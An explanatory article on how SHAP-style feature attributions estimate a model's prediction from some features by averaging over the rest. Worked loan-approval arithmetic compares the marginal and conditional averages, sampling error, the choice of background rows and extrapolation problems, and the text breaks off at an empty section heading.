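# Estimating a model's prediction from some of its input features by averaging over the rest

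## What a model predicts when it sees only some of its inputs

A predictive model is a function that takes a fixed list of inputs, called features, and returns a number. A bank's model might take an applicant's income, age and employment record and return the probability that the applicant will repay a loan. Explaining a prediction usually means working out how much each feature contributed to it. Many methods for doing this need the prediction the model would make from only some of the features, which the model itself does not supply. The usual way to estimate it is to keep those features at their actual values, fill in the rest with values from the training data (the past cases the model learned from) and average the resulting outputs. SHAP, one of the most popular tools for explaining predictions, works this way. Different versions of the calculation can give different results for the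 same model and applicant.

A lender might have training data on ten applicants, with two yes/no features for each: whether they have a steady job and whether they own a home.

| Steady job | Owns home | Training rows | Model output |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 4 | 0.9 |
| yes | no | 1 | 0.3 |
| no | yes | 1 | 0.5 |
| no | no | 4 | 0.1 |

A new applicant has both a job and a home, so the model returns 0.9. We call this applicant's values, yes-yes, the explained input and write them as x*. The average output over the ten training rows is (4 × 0.9 + 0.3 + 0.5 + 4 × 0.1) / 10 = 0.48, so the new applicant's output is 0.42 above the average. An explanation should divide that 0.42 between the job and the home. The division is not obvious because the features interact. A job raises the output by 0.2 for someone without a home and by 0.4 for someone with one.

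### Why the model needs a rule from outside

Suppose the lender knows about the job but not the home. The model f needs both values to produce an output, just as a + b can't be computed without b. Most models cannot handle arbitrary patterns of missing values, as Lundberg and Lee (2017) note in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP.

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) gives the requirements for a stand-in for f that takes an input and a set S of features. Its output must not depend on the values of any features outside S, and it must equal f when S contains every feature. For the loan model, these conditions determine the answer when the lender knows both facts about an applicant, but they allow any answer when the lender knows only about the job, so a further rule is needed to choose one.

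The features in S are the known features, and the rest are the missing features. The literature also calls S a coalition, a term from game theory. The value function v(S) is the number used as the model's prediction for x* when only the features in S are known. When all features are known, v({job, home}) = f(x*) = 0.9. When none are known, v(∅) depends on the rule used, and it is 0.48 under the averaging rules defined below.

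The rule that needs the least computation is to fill in the missing features from a fixed reference input, called a baseline. If the baseline is an applicant with neither a job nor a home, then v({job}) = f(yes, no) = 0.3 and v(∅) = 0.1. The answer depends heavily on the baseline. If it were an applicant with both, every v(S) would be 0.9 and neither feature would seem to matter. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with a linear model of height, weight and gender and a baseline of all zeros. Gender gets no credit for a man's prediction if the data code "male" as 0, but gets −10 if they code it as 1, although the model's predictions are the same in both cases. Using the average value of each feature as the baseline avoids this problem, but then the model has to process inputs that no real applicant could have, such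 as a value halfway between owning a home and not owning one.

A more laborious solution is to train a separate model for each subset of features, such as one that uses only the job and another that uses only the home, so that no model is missing an input. But d features have 2^d subsets, so ten features require 1,024 models and twenty require more than a million. The partial predictions also no longer come from the model being examined. If the lender's model scores homeowners without jobs too favorably, there is no particular reason to expect a home-only model trained from scratch to make the same error.

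Averaging avoids both retraining the model and relying on a single reference applicant. We fill in the missing features with many different values, run the original f on each completed input, and take the mean of the predictions. We still have to choose where those values come from.

### The marginal and the conditional average

Let X be a row drawn at random from the data, X_S its values on the known features and X_rest its values on the missing ones. Let x*_S be the explained input's values on the known features. The marginal average is

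v(S) = E[f(x*_S, X_rest)]

where E means the expected value, or long-run average. In words: pick a training row at random, overwrite its known features with those of x*, run the model on the result, and average over all such rows. The training rows that supply the missing values are the background rows, and each combination of values from x* and values from a background row is a spliced input. The draw takes no account of whether the background row resembles the explained input in any way.

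The conditional average is

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x*_S]

where the vertical bar means "given that". In words: average the model's output over only those cases that have the same values as x* on every known feature. In the training data these are the matching rows. There is no splicing here, because a matching row already has the right values.

Chen and colleagues describe the marginal and conditional averages as by far the most common choices in practice. In the loan data, when we know only that an applicant has a steady job, the marginal average is 0.60 and the conditional average is 0.78. They differ because the marginal average fills in the missing answer using the rate of home ownership among all applicants, which is one half, while the conditional average uses the rate among applicants with a steady job, which is four in five.

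They coincide when the known features are statistically independent of the missing ones, meaning that the values of one group carry no information about the values of the other. The reason takes two steps:

E[f(X) | X_S = x*_S] = E[f(x*_S, X_rest) | X_S = x*_S] = E[f(x*_S, X_rest)]

The first equality always holds, since the known features equal x*_S in every matching case. The second holds when the known features are independent of the missing ones, because the condition then has no effect on the distribution of X_rest. The missing features may still depend on one another. In *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, Rozenfeld (2024) describes the condition as a lack of correlation, which is a little too weak. A number spread evenly around zero is uncorrelated with its square but completely determines it, so a model that uses both would have different marginal and conditional averages.

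The marginal average is the result of applying the baseline rule with each training row as the baseline and averaging the answers. This is why *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) calls the attribution method built on it "random baseline" Shapley. The conditional average is related to the separate-model approach. If the full model predicts repayment as well as its features allow, then averaging its outputs over the matching cases gives the best prediction available from the known features alone, and a well-trained separate model would approximate the same number.

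Many authors call the marginal average "interventional" because it amounts to setting some inputs and leaving the others as they were. Chen and colleagues point out that the intervention is on the model's inputs, so setting the "job" field to yes doesn't change whether the person has a job. The conditional average is also called "observational". The marginal and conditional averages are also known as "off-manifold" and "on-manifold", where the manifold is the region in which real data lie. Splicing can produce combinations outside that region, such as Rozenfeld's example of a driver's licence held by someone under sixteen.

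### What v(S) is for

The simplest use is to remove one feature and see how far the prediction moves:

change for feature i = f(x*) − v(all features except i)

Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko proposed a method of this kind in 2008, as did Lemaire and colleagues. It is quick because it needs only one value of v per feature, but it can give badly wrong results when features can substitute for each other. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) illustrates this with the logical expression "1 OR 1", which is true if at least one of its terms is 1. If either term is hidden, the result is still certain to be 1, so the method assigns no contribution to either term.

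Their remedy is to look at every subset, and the way they combine the subsets turns out to be the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint enterprise among its members. Chen and colleagues use the picture of a company whose profit v(S) depends on which employees S come to work. For a model, the employees are features and the profit is the partial prediction. A feature's Shapley value is its average effect on v(S) when one adds the features one at a time, in every possible order. For d features,

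φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φ_i is the share of the prediction credited to feature i, its attribution, and the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The second bracket is the change in v when i joins S. The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features there are only two orderings, each with weight one half:

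φ_job = ½ [ v({job}) − v(∅) ] + ½ [ v({job, home}) − v({home}) ]

and the formula for the home is the same with the names exchanged.

With neither a job nor a home as the baseline, v(∅) = 0.1, v({job}) = 0.3, v({home}) = 0.5 and v({job, home}) = 0.9. The job gets ½(0.2) + ½(0.4) = 0.3 and the home gets ½(0.4) + ½(0.6) = 0.5. These add up to 0.8, the difference between 0.9 and 0.1. Removing one feature at a time would instead give the job 0.4 and the home 0.6, which add up to 1.0 because the extra 0.2 from having both would count twice. In the OR example, with 0 and 1 equally likely for each term, v(∅) is ¾ and every other v(S) is 1, so each term gets ⅛.

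The attributions always add up to f(x*) − v(∅), so those of the two loan features total 0.42 under either averaging rule. The split between them depends on v({job}) and v({home}), and these are the values that differ between the marginal and the conditional average.

Much of the Shapley value's appeal comes from a uniqueness theorem, which shows that it is the only way to divide the total that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the whole, features with identical effects on v get identical shares, a feature that never changes v gets nothing, and the shares for the sum of two games are the sums of the shares. These conditions determine how to divide the total once v is given, but not how to get v from a model. Sundararajan and Najmi argue that this undermines the theorem as a reason to trust any particular explanation, because different choices of v lead to very different attributions.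 Researchers still disagree about which average is right.

### How the averages came into use

Early work trained a separate model for each subset of features. Covert and colleagues trace this approach to Lipovetsky and Conklin, who used it for linear regression in 2001. Štrumbelj, Kononenko and Robnik-Šikonja applied it to individual predictions in *Explaining instance classifications with interactions of subsets of feature values* (2009). They retrained the classifier on each subset, classified the same case again, and compared the results.

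A year later Štrumbelj and Kononenko dropped the retraining and instead averaged the original classifier's output over all possible combinations of the missing features' values, weighting each combination equally. They chose uniform weights because they did not want to assume in advance that some values mattered more than others. As a result, rare combinations count as much as common ones. On the loan data the uniform rule gives v(∅) = (0.9 + 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.1) / 4 = 0.45 instead of 0.48, because it gives the two mixed combinations half of the weight when they make up only a fifth of the rows.

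In *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions*, Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2013) defined a prediction from known features as the conditional average. To make the computation manageable, they then assumed that all features are independent. This approach, a conditional definition followed by an independence assumption, is usually associated with SHAP, which was published four years later.

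In 2016, Datta, Sen and Zick addressed the problem in the context of discrimination in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*. They imagined a moving company that uses a model to hire staff, where gender and the ability to lift heavy weights are correlated. An auditor wants to know which of the two the model uses. Their test gives each woman a random value for gender, keeps her other features the same, and checks whether the approval rate changes. In their example, randomizing gender doesn't change the rate, but randomizing lifting ability raises it. They draw the values at random to break the link between the replaced feature and the others.

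Sundararajan and Najmi, like Covert and colleagues, classify this method, known as QII, as drawing from a product of single-feature distributions, where each missing feature is drawn from its own distribution without regard to any other feature, known or missing. (On the loan data, such a product again gives 0.45 for the empty set, since exactly half of the applicants have a job and half own a home.) This classification is correct when QII replaces one feature. For several features, however, Datta and colleagues specify the marginal average, which draws the replaced features from their joint distribution and so preserves any relations among them.

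Lundberg and Lee brought these strands together the following year. They defined SHAP values as the Shapley values of the conditional average, and then simplified in stages. Assuming that the features are independent turns the conditional average into the marginal one:

E[f(X) | X_S = x*_S] ≈ E[f(x*_S, X_rest)]

If we also assume that the model is linear, we can replace the whole average with a single run of the model, f(x*_S, E[X_rest]), using average values for the missing features. "A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions" describes both the independence and linearity assumptions as optional. But Kernel SHAP, the paper's method for models of any type, used the independence assumption in practice, and the accompanying software adopted the marginal average as its default. That software did much to popularize Shapley values, so many people have used code that computes a different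 quantity from the one the paper defines.

By 2020 there were enough variants for Covert and colleagues to sort 26 explanation methods by three choices. One is how the method removes features. Another is which behaviour of the model it studies, such as a single prediction or the error over a whole dataset. The last is how it condenses the results, whether by removing one feature at a time, by Shapley values, or by searching for a small set of features that preserves the prediction. Any option on one list can go with any option on the others. The removal rules they found are these, with some of the methods they place under each:

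| How the method handles missing features | Examples |
|---|---|
| Sets them to zero or another default value | Occlusion and RISE, both for images |
| Blurs part of an image or extends neighbouring pixels | Meaningful Perturbations, MIR |
| Fills them in with a generative model | FIDO-CA |
| Averages over uniform draws | Štrumbelj and Kononenko's 2010 method |
| Averages over draws from single-feature distributions | QII |
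| Averages over replacement values that depend on the original one | LIME for tables |
| Marginal average | Kernel SHAP, permutation tests |
| Conditional average | SHAP as defined, SAGE |
| Averages over the branches of a decision tree | TreeSHAP |
| Trains one model to cope with gaps | L2X, REAL-X, INVASE |
| Trains a separate model for each subset | Štrumbelj and colleagues' 2009 method |

Two of these rules fail the requirement that the hidden values have no influence, and Covert and colleagues conclude that neither fully removes the feature. The first is blurring, which can leave a mountain in a photograph recognizable. The second is used by LIME, a method that fits a simple model around one prediction. LIME can replace a category in a table with any value other than the original, so the replacement still shows that the original was a different value.

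Two people who both report "Shapley values" for the same prediction may mean different averages. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that recent releases of widely used software such as TreeSHAP default to the marginal average. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional average standard and sets the marginal one aside. *Shapley Value Estimation for Multi-Site Data with Blockwise-Missing Features* (2026) adopts the marginal average. It objects that the conditional average, although it respects the dependence between features, requires knowing how the missing features are distributed given the known ones, which is hard to estimate when there are many features. The marginal average needs only the training rows and the model.

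## Averaging over all training rows: the marginal estimate

To estimate the marginal average v(S) for an explained input x*:

1. Fix the known features at their values in x*.
2. Draw K background rows at random from the training data.
3. Build K spliced inputs, each with the known values from x* and the missing values from one background row.
4. Run the model on every spliced input.
5. Average the K outputs.

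In symbols,

v̂(S) = (1/K) Σ_k f(x*_S, x^k_rest)

where x^k_rest stands for the missing features' values in the k-th background row, and the hat marks an estimate. This is a Monte Carlo estimate, an average over random draws that stands in for an exact sum.

Kernel SHAP estimates v(S) this way. *Explaining Individual Predictions When Features Are Dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) separates the method into this estimate of v(S) and a regression that turns the values into attributions without going through every subset. Only the estimate of v(S) relies on the independence assumption.

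The loan data have only ten rows, so we can use them all. Five of the ten applicants own a home. Setting the job to "yes" in every row therefore gives five outputs of 0.9 and five of 0.3, and v({job}) = 0.6. Setting the home to "yes" gives five outputs of 0.9 and five of 0.5, so v({home}) = 0.7. We already have v(∅) = 0.48 and v({job, home}) = 0.9, so the attributions are

φ_job = ½(0.60 − 0.48) + ½(0.90 − 0.70) = 0.16

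φ_home = ½(0.70 − 0.48) + ½(0.90 − 0.60) = 0.26

and they add up to 0.42, as they must.

### Sampling error and cost

With a large training set, running the model on every row for every subset takes too long, so most users draw a sample. Let σ² be the variance of the model's output over the spliced inputs for a given S. The variances of independent draws add up, so the sum of K outputs has variance Kσ². Dividing the sum by K divides its variance by K², which leaves σ²/K. The standard error, or typical distance between the estimate and the true average, is the square root of that:

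standard error = σ / √K

When we know only that the applicant has a job, the output is 0.9 or 0.3 with equal chance. Both lie 0.3 from the mean, so σ = 0.3. A hundred draws give a standard error of 0.03, and reducing it to 0.01 takes nine times as many draws, or 900. The number of features doesn't appear in the formula, so estimating v(S) to a given precision takes no more draws with fifty missing features than with one, unless the outputs vary more. We can estimate σ from the same K outputs. Chen and colleagues point out that if the background rows are random draws from the data distribution, the estimate of v(S) is unbiased, meaning that its errors average to zero over repeated draws.

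Attributions combine several estimates of v, so their errors take a little more work. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, complained that existing methods used small samples of background rows without reporting how uncertain the results were. They also showed how to find out. The Shapley formula only adds, subtracts and multiplies by fixed weights, so it doesn't matter whether we average over background rows before applying it or afterwards. We can compute a full set of attributions against each background row, as if that row were the only baseline, and then average them. On the loan data:

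| Background row | Number of rows | Attribution to job | Attribution to home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job and home | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Job, no home | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Home, no job | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Neither | 4 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The averages over the ten rows are 0.16 and 0.26 again. The error follows directly from the spread within each column, which has a standard deviation of about 0.16 for the job and 0.26 for the home. With 100 random rows, the standard errors are therefore 0.016 and 0.026. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, from 0.13 to 0.19 for the job and from 0.21 to 0.31 for the home. That is enough to say the home matters more. With ten random rows, the intervals would run from 0.06 to 0.26 and from 0.10 to 0.42, and we could rank the two features in the wrong order.

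The number of model runs is the number of subsets times the number of background rows. Ten features have 1,024 subsets, so with 100 background rows a single explanation takes 102,400 runs. Twenty features would take about 105 million. Most software therefore evaluates only a sample of the subsets, which adds error. For linear models and decision trees, exact formulas make sampling unnecessary.

### Whole rows, separate features or uniform values

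The algorithm copies all the missing values from the same background row, which preserves the relations among them. The two alternatives lose these relations because they draw each missing value separately, either from the feature's own distribution or uniformly. All three methods ignore the known features when choosing the missing values. When only one feature is missing, copying from whole rows gives the same estimate as drawing from that feature's own distribution.

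Merrick and Taly compare the three on a variation of Datta and colleagues' moving company. Half of the applicants are men who lift well, 40% are men who don't, and the remaining 10% are women who don't. The model hires only men who lift well. For a man who gets hired, with an output of 1, the results are:

| How the missing values are drawn | v(∅) | v({male}) | v({lifting}) | Attribution to male | Attribution to lifting |
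|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole rows | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Each feature separately | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.075 | 0.475 |
| Uniformly | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

The hiring rule treats sex and lifting the same way, and this man meets both conditions. Merrick and Taly therefore find the unequal shares unintuitive and attribute them to the input distribution, because nine in ten applicants are men and a random draw usually supplies "male" anyway. One can also defend the unequal shares, because lifting well distinguishes this man from the typical applicant much more than being male does. Uniform draws describe the rule apart from the people it applies to, but a quarter of the draws for v(∅) are then women who lift well, and this applicant pool contains none. Merrick and Taly warn that with real data, so many uniform draws can come from irrelevant regions that they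 hide how the model behaves on ordinary cases.

The choice between whole rows and separate draws seems to matter much less. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) compared eight versions of the Shapley value on five datasets about credit, income, maternal health and fraud. Whole rows and separate draws ranked features similarly. They also had the same average scores, 0.16 and 0.75, on two tests that delete or restore features in order of attributed importance. The researchers then showed the explanations to 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, who reviewed 3,735 cases in total. The reviewers found explanations from separate draws clearer than average (an odds ratio of 1.52) and those from uniform draws less clear (0.79). The odds ratio for whole rows was 1.18, too close to 1 to count as a difference. No version made the reviewers' decisions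 more accurate. Chance may partly explain why separate draws seemed clearer than whole rows, since the two gave such similar attributions. Whole rows also take no more effort to draw, so there is little reason to draw the missing features separately.

### Partial dependence

Statisticians were using this average before it appeared in Shapley values. In *Greedy function approximation* (2001), Jerome Friedman introduced gradient boosting, which builds a predictor out of many small decision trees. To show what such a predictor had learned, he set one or two features to a chosen value in every training row, averaged the model's outputs, and plotted the average as the chosen value changed. This curve is called a partial dependence plot. If the background rows are the whole training set, the marginal v(S) is the height of the curve at the explained input's values. On the loan data, the partial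 dependence on the job is 0.3 at "no" and 0.6 at "yes", and the 0.6 is v({job}).

Friedman also worked out when the average recovers a feature's real role in the model. Suppose the model is a sum of two parts, f(x) = g(x_S) + h(x_rest), so that the known and missing features don't interact. Then

v(S) = g(x*_S) + E[h(X_rest)]

The last term is a constant, so v(S) differs from g only by that constant, however strongly the features are correlated. If the model is a product of two parts, v(S) is g times a constant. The conditional average doesn't have this property, because the missing features' values vary with the known ones, so the average includes some of the missing features' effect. Friedman preferred the marginal average for this reason.

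Subtracting v(∅) from the formula above leaves g(x*_S) − E[g(X_S)]. If the model is a sum of one term per feature, a feature's attribution is therefore its term minus that term's average, and doesn't depend on any other feature. This no longer holds when features interact. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a model that predicts heart disease. Among the 50 patients most similar to a particular patient, the attribution to age rose with age, which suggests that the model would predict a higher risk for this patient if they were older. But when the researchers raised the patient's age and changed nothing else, the predicted risk fell. The attributions to the other features also depend on age, and a plot of the age attributions doesn't show those changes. Partial dependence plots lose information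 in a similar way. The loan plot shows a job adding 0.3, the average of the 0.2 it adds for people without a home and the 0.4 it adds for people with one.

### Choosing the background rows

An attribution compares the explained input with the background rows, so changing those rows can change the attribution even without sampling error. Chen and colleagues use the example of an older man's predicted risk of death. With a background of older men, the attributions explain why his risk differs from that of other older men, so his age and sex will account for little of the difference.

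The same thing happens with the loan if we use only the five homeowners as background rows. Four of them have a job and one does not, so v(∅) rises to (4 × 0.9 + 0.5) / 5 = 0.82. The job now gets 0.08 and the home gets 0. These attributions are consistent with the earlier ones of 0.16 and 0.26 because they compare the applicant's score with the average homeowner's instead of the average applicant's. Readers therefore need to know which background rows were used to interpret an attribution.

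After choosing a population, we must decide how many rows to take from it. *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) found that both SHAP values and feature rankings became more stable as the background set grew. It recommends using as many rows as computing time allows, up to the whole training set, and starting with a trial run of about 100 rows to see how long the computation takes. The study covered only one dataset and one deep-learning model, but the formula σ/√K also implies that stability improves with more rows.

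Rare values need more rows than you might expect from the formula. Suppose one applicant in a hundred has been bankrupt, and we are explaining the prediction for someone who hasn't. A random set of 100 background rows has a 37% chance (0.99^100) of containing no bankrupt applicant. If it contains none, every spliced input has "not bankrupt" in that field, and the attribution to bankruptcy is exactly zero, even if the model relies on it heavily. The estimated standard error for that attribution is also zero, because the field is the same in every row, so it doesn't reveal the error.

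Careful selection can make up for a small number of rows. Chen and colleagues say that a large background set can safely be random, but that k-means clustering, which groups similar rows, helps a small one cover the data. If the centre of each group is used in place of its members, the background rows are averages instead of real cases, and the estimate is no longer guaranteed to be unbiased. *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression* (2024) uses kernel thinning, which looks for a small set of rows whose distribution is closer to that of the full data than a random sample's would be. Its explanations were more accurate than those from random rows and varied less between runs.

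### Spliced inputs that resemble no real case

More background rows reduce the sampling error, but they don't make the spliced inputs more realistic. In the calculation of v({job}), half of the spliced inputs describe someone with a job and no home, but only one of the ten training rows does. So half the outputs being averaged are a value of 0.3 that the model had only one row to learn from. If that output were 0.5 instead, the model's predictions would change on only that one training row, but v({job}) would rise from 0.6 to 0.7, and the attributions would change from 0.16 and 0.26 to 0.20 each.

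Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, put a limit on how far such changes can go. Take two models whose outputs all lie between −B and B. Let Q be the share of spliced inputs that fall inside the region where real data lie, and let δ be the largest difference between the two models within that region. Then their values of v(S) satisfy

|v(S) − v′(S)| ≤ δQ + 2B(1 − Q)

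If the models agree on every realistic input, δ is zero and only the last term remains. For models that return probabilities, the limit is then 1 − Q, because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. If a fifth of the spliced inputs are unrealistic, two models that agree on every realistic input can still differ by up to 0.2 in v(S). The conditional average uses only realistic inputs, so Q is 1 and v(S) is the same for both models.

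How much this matters in practice depends on the data and the model. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) ran several experiments on this in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*. The clearest uses artificial data for which they knew the right explanation. They generated 10,000 cases with 20 numerical features. Each case had a hidden value, 0 or 1, and in 99% of cases every feature was a noisy reading of that value. In the other 1%, the outliers, the first five features were noisy readings of the opposite value, so an outlier could have five features near 0 and fifteen near 1. They trained an isolation forest, a standard outlier detector made of decision trees, and it classified every case correctly. They then computed Shapley values for the outliers and counted an explanation as correct only if the five faulty features received the five largest attributions.

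With the marginal average, a quarter of the explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest. Far fewer were wrong with the conditional average over the whole range. The researchers had written the formulas that generated the data, so they could draw from the exact distributions for both averages. The gap therefore can't be due to poor estimates of those distributions.

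The errors come from the splicing. Suppose the known features are five of the sound ones, all near 1. About half of the background rows have a hidden value of 0, and splicing one of them in produces a case with five features near 1 and fifteen near 0. The detector correctly flags it as an outlier. The average output is therefore high even before any of the faulty features are known, and sound features get credit that belongs to the faulty ones. Frye and colleagues confirmed this by showing that the detector's outputs on spliced inputs and on real cases had very different distributions. This test is close to a worst case for the marginal average, because an outlier detector responds to disagreement between features and splicing creates it. The marginal average may be more accurate for a model that predicts house prices or loan repayments.

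Another experiment used real measurements of abalone, a kind of shellfish. A neural network used eight physical measurements to predict whether each animal was older or younger than the median age, with 78% accuracy. Frye and colleagues computed attributions for the probability the network gave the correct answer and averaged them over the data. These averages, called global Shapley values, add up to a measure of the network's accuracy minus a term for how common each class is. The marginal average gave one measurement a large negative value, which, read as a contribution to accuracy, would mean that the network does better without it. The conditional values were all positive. Seven of the eight measurements are lengths and weights, which are tightly correlated, so most spliced inputs describe animals with impossible proportions.

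Frye and colleagues reproduced the negative value in a smaller example, whose variables one can think of as severity of illness, intensity of treatment and death. Sicker patients get more treatment and die more often, but among equally sick patients treatment slightly lowers the risk. The researchers blame the negative value for treatment on spliced inputs that are rare in the data, such as mildly ill patients with intensive treatment. A more charitable reading is that the marginal attribution describes the model accurately here, and the mistake is to read it as a share of the accuracy. At any given severity, treatment lowers the model's predicted risk of death. Most of the patients who die have had intensive treatment, so on average treatment moves the prediction away from the correct answer.

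In the third experiment, Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on US census records from 1994 to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They compared it with a second network that made the same prediction for 98.5% of the records and was equally accurate on new ones. The marginal average gave sex a positive global value in the first network and zero in the second, while the conditional average gave similar explanations for both. The zero correctly shows that changing the entry for sex does not change the second network's output. But it is misleading about whether men and women get different predictions, because the two networks are almost the same in that respect. Someone could therefore build a model whose dependence on a sensitive feature such as sex does not show up in marginal explanations.

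The problem is easy to see in images. Frye and colleagues kept some pixels of a handwritten digit and filled in the rest from other digits, which produced a jumble of broken strokes. When they explained a digit classifier with the marginal average, most of the credit came from subsets in which nearly all the pixels were known. With fewer known pixels, the image was too garbled for the classifier to make a sensible prediction. The conditional average needed far fewer known pixels, and its explanations showed the digit's strokes more clearly.

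### How models extrapolate

A model's prediction for an unrealistic input depends on the type of model. The fullest study of this concerns permutation importance, an older method that shuffles one feature's values among the rows and measures how much worse the predictions become. Shuffling creates the same spliced inputs as the marginal average does when one feature is missing. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a dataset that records sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women, and the model has to extrapolate, or make predictions where it had no data to learn from.

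They tested the effect with ten features spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an outcome that was a weighted sum of the features plus a little noise. The first five features had a weight of 1, and the others had weights of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. They generated 2,000 rows, trained a linear model, a random forest (an average of many decision trees) and a small neural network, and repeated the process 50 times. When all the features were independent, the rankings from all three models were correct. When the first two features had a correlation of 0.9, the rankings from the forest and the neural network placed those two above the other three features with the same weight, and often above the feature with a weight of 1.2. The linear model's ranking stayed correct.

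To see why, consider a simpler case in which the outcome depends only on feature A, and feature B is strongly correlated with A but otherwise irrelevant. Almost all the data then lie along the diagonal from low A and B to high A and B, leaving the other two corners empty. A decision tree divides the space into boxes and predicts the average outcome of the training rows in each box. A box that covers an empty corner must extend to one end of the diagonal or the other to include any rows. Some trees in the forest therefore predict a low outcome in that corner and others a high one, so the forest's prediction there depends on B as well as on A. Shuffling B moves many cases into these corners, so B appears to matter. Neural networks fail in a different way. Hooker and Mentch trained 100 of them on such data and found that their predictions differed from one another much more in the empty corners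 than along the diagonal.

The linear model avoids this problem because it is a sum of separate terms, so the effect of changing one feature doesn't depend on the others. This is no longer true once the model includes interactions. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, found the problem when they fitted a linear regression to Boston house prices with an added term for the product of each pair of features. The model accounted for about 92% of the variation in prices it had not been trained on. For one house with a price of 8.8 (in thousands of dollars), it predicted 6.0, but the SHAP value for the property tax rate was 448. The average price is about 22.5, and the SHAP values have to add up to the difference between the prediction and the average, so those of the other twelve features must have totalled roughly −460.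 The model had predicted prices near −1,000 for some of the spliced inputs used to calculate these values.

Borgonovo and colleagues judged the overall effect of extrapolation to be low in the other models they trained on the same data, a neural network and a random forest. But in the neural network, the permutation importance of highway access was still about 300% higher than when they restricted the shuffling to produce more realistic rows. A random forest can only return averages of outcomes it was trained on, so it can't predict a price of −1,000, and its errors on unrealistic inputs are harder to spot.

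Borgonovo and colleagues also repeated Hooker and Mentch's simulation. Shuffling again inflated the importance of the two correlated features in the random forest, but in the neural network their importance stayed close to what it had been without the correlation. The network accounted for about 99% of the variation in new cases, compared with 85% for the forest, so it may have approximated the true weighted sum closely enough to extrapolate correctly. They still count its results as wrong, along with the linear model's, because they treat conditional importance as the true value. Conditional importance should fall from 0.167 to 0.033 for each correlated feature, since either feature can largely stand in for the other. So part of the gap they report comes from extrapolation and part from measuring a different quantity.

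Users can check for extrapolation in their own models by plotting the outputs on the spliced inputs next to the outputs on real rows, as Frye and colleagues and Borgonovo and colleagues did. This takes no extra runs on the spliced inputs, because computing the marginal estimate already produced those outputs. Predicted prices of −1,000 would stand out. A plot that looks normal is weaker evidence, since a model can return an ordinary number for an impossible case.

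## Averaging over matching training rows and what happens when few match

The most direct way to estimate the conditional average is to average the model's outputs on the matching rows, the training rows that agree with x* on every known feature:

v̂(S) = (1/n_S) Σ_k f(x^k)

Here n_S is the number of matching rows, and the sum runs over all of them.

Five applicants in the loan data have a steady job, and four of those five own a home. So v({job}) = (4 × 0.9 + 0.3) / 5 = 0.78. Five applicants own a home, and four of those have a job, so v({home}) = (4 × 0.9 + 0.5) / 5 = 0.82. The values for no features and for both are still 0.48 and 0.9, which gives

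φ_job = ½(0.78 − 0.48) + ½(0.90 − 0.82) = 0.19

φ_home = ½(0.82 − 0.48) + ½(0.90 − 0.78) = 0.23

The marginal attributions were 0.16 and 0.26. Applicants who have a job are more likely to own a home, and vice versa, so each feature now gets some credit for the other. The job's attribution gains more from this because owning a home adds more to the model's output than having a job does.

Counting combinations gives the same answer. In *shapr*, a paper on the software package of that name, Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025) describe a method for categorical features that counts how often each combination of values occurs and converts the counts into conditional probabilities. They recommend it for features with few possible values. In the example, four in five applicants with a job own a home, so v({job}) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78.

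### Removing rows one feature at a time

Sundararajan and Najmi turn exact matching into a short algorithm for Shapley values:

1. Start with all the training rows and average the model's outputs on them.
2. Put the features in some order.
3. Take the first feature, delete every row that differs from x* on it, and average the outputs on the rows that remain. Credit the change in the average to that feature.
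4. Do the same with each later feature, deleting only from the rows that are left.
5. Repeat for every order and average each feature's credits.

Deleting from the surviving rows is enough, because adding a feature to S can never bring a row back. A row that agrees with x* on a larger set of features also agrees with it on every smaller set inside that one. Sundararajan and Najmi call this property downward closure. The loan data have two possible orders:

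| Order | At the start | After the first feature | After the second feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job, then home | 10 rows, average 0.48 | 5 rows, average 0.78 | 4 rows, average 0.90 |
| Home, then job | 10 rows, average 0.48 | 5 rows, average 0.82 | 4 rows, average 0.90 |

The job raises the average by 0.30 in one order and 0.08 in the other, and the mean of the two is 0.19 again.

The algorithm needs few model runs because every output it averages comes from a real row. We can run the model once on each row, store the results, and reuse them for every subset and every input we explain. With 10,000 rows that makes 10,000 runs, whereas a marginal estimate with ten features and 100 background rows takes 102,400 runs for a single explanation. There are still too many orders to go through (3,628,800 for ten features), but a random sample of them is enough.

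We don't need the model if we have its predictions. Cohort Shapley, from Mase, Owen and Seiler's *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* (2019), averages the predictions for people who resemble, on the known features, the person whose prediction is being explained. If "resemble" means having exactly the same values, the method is the same as Sundararajan and Najmi's.

### Data with enough matches

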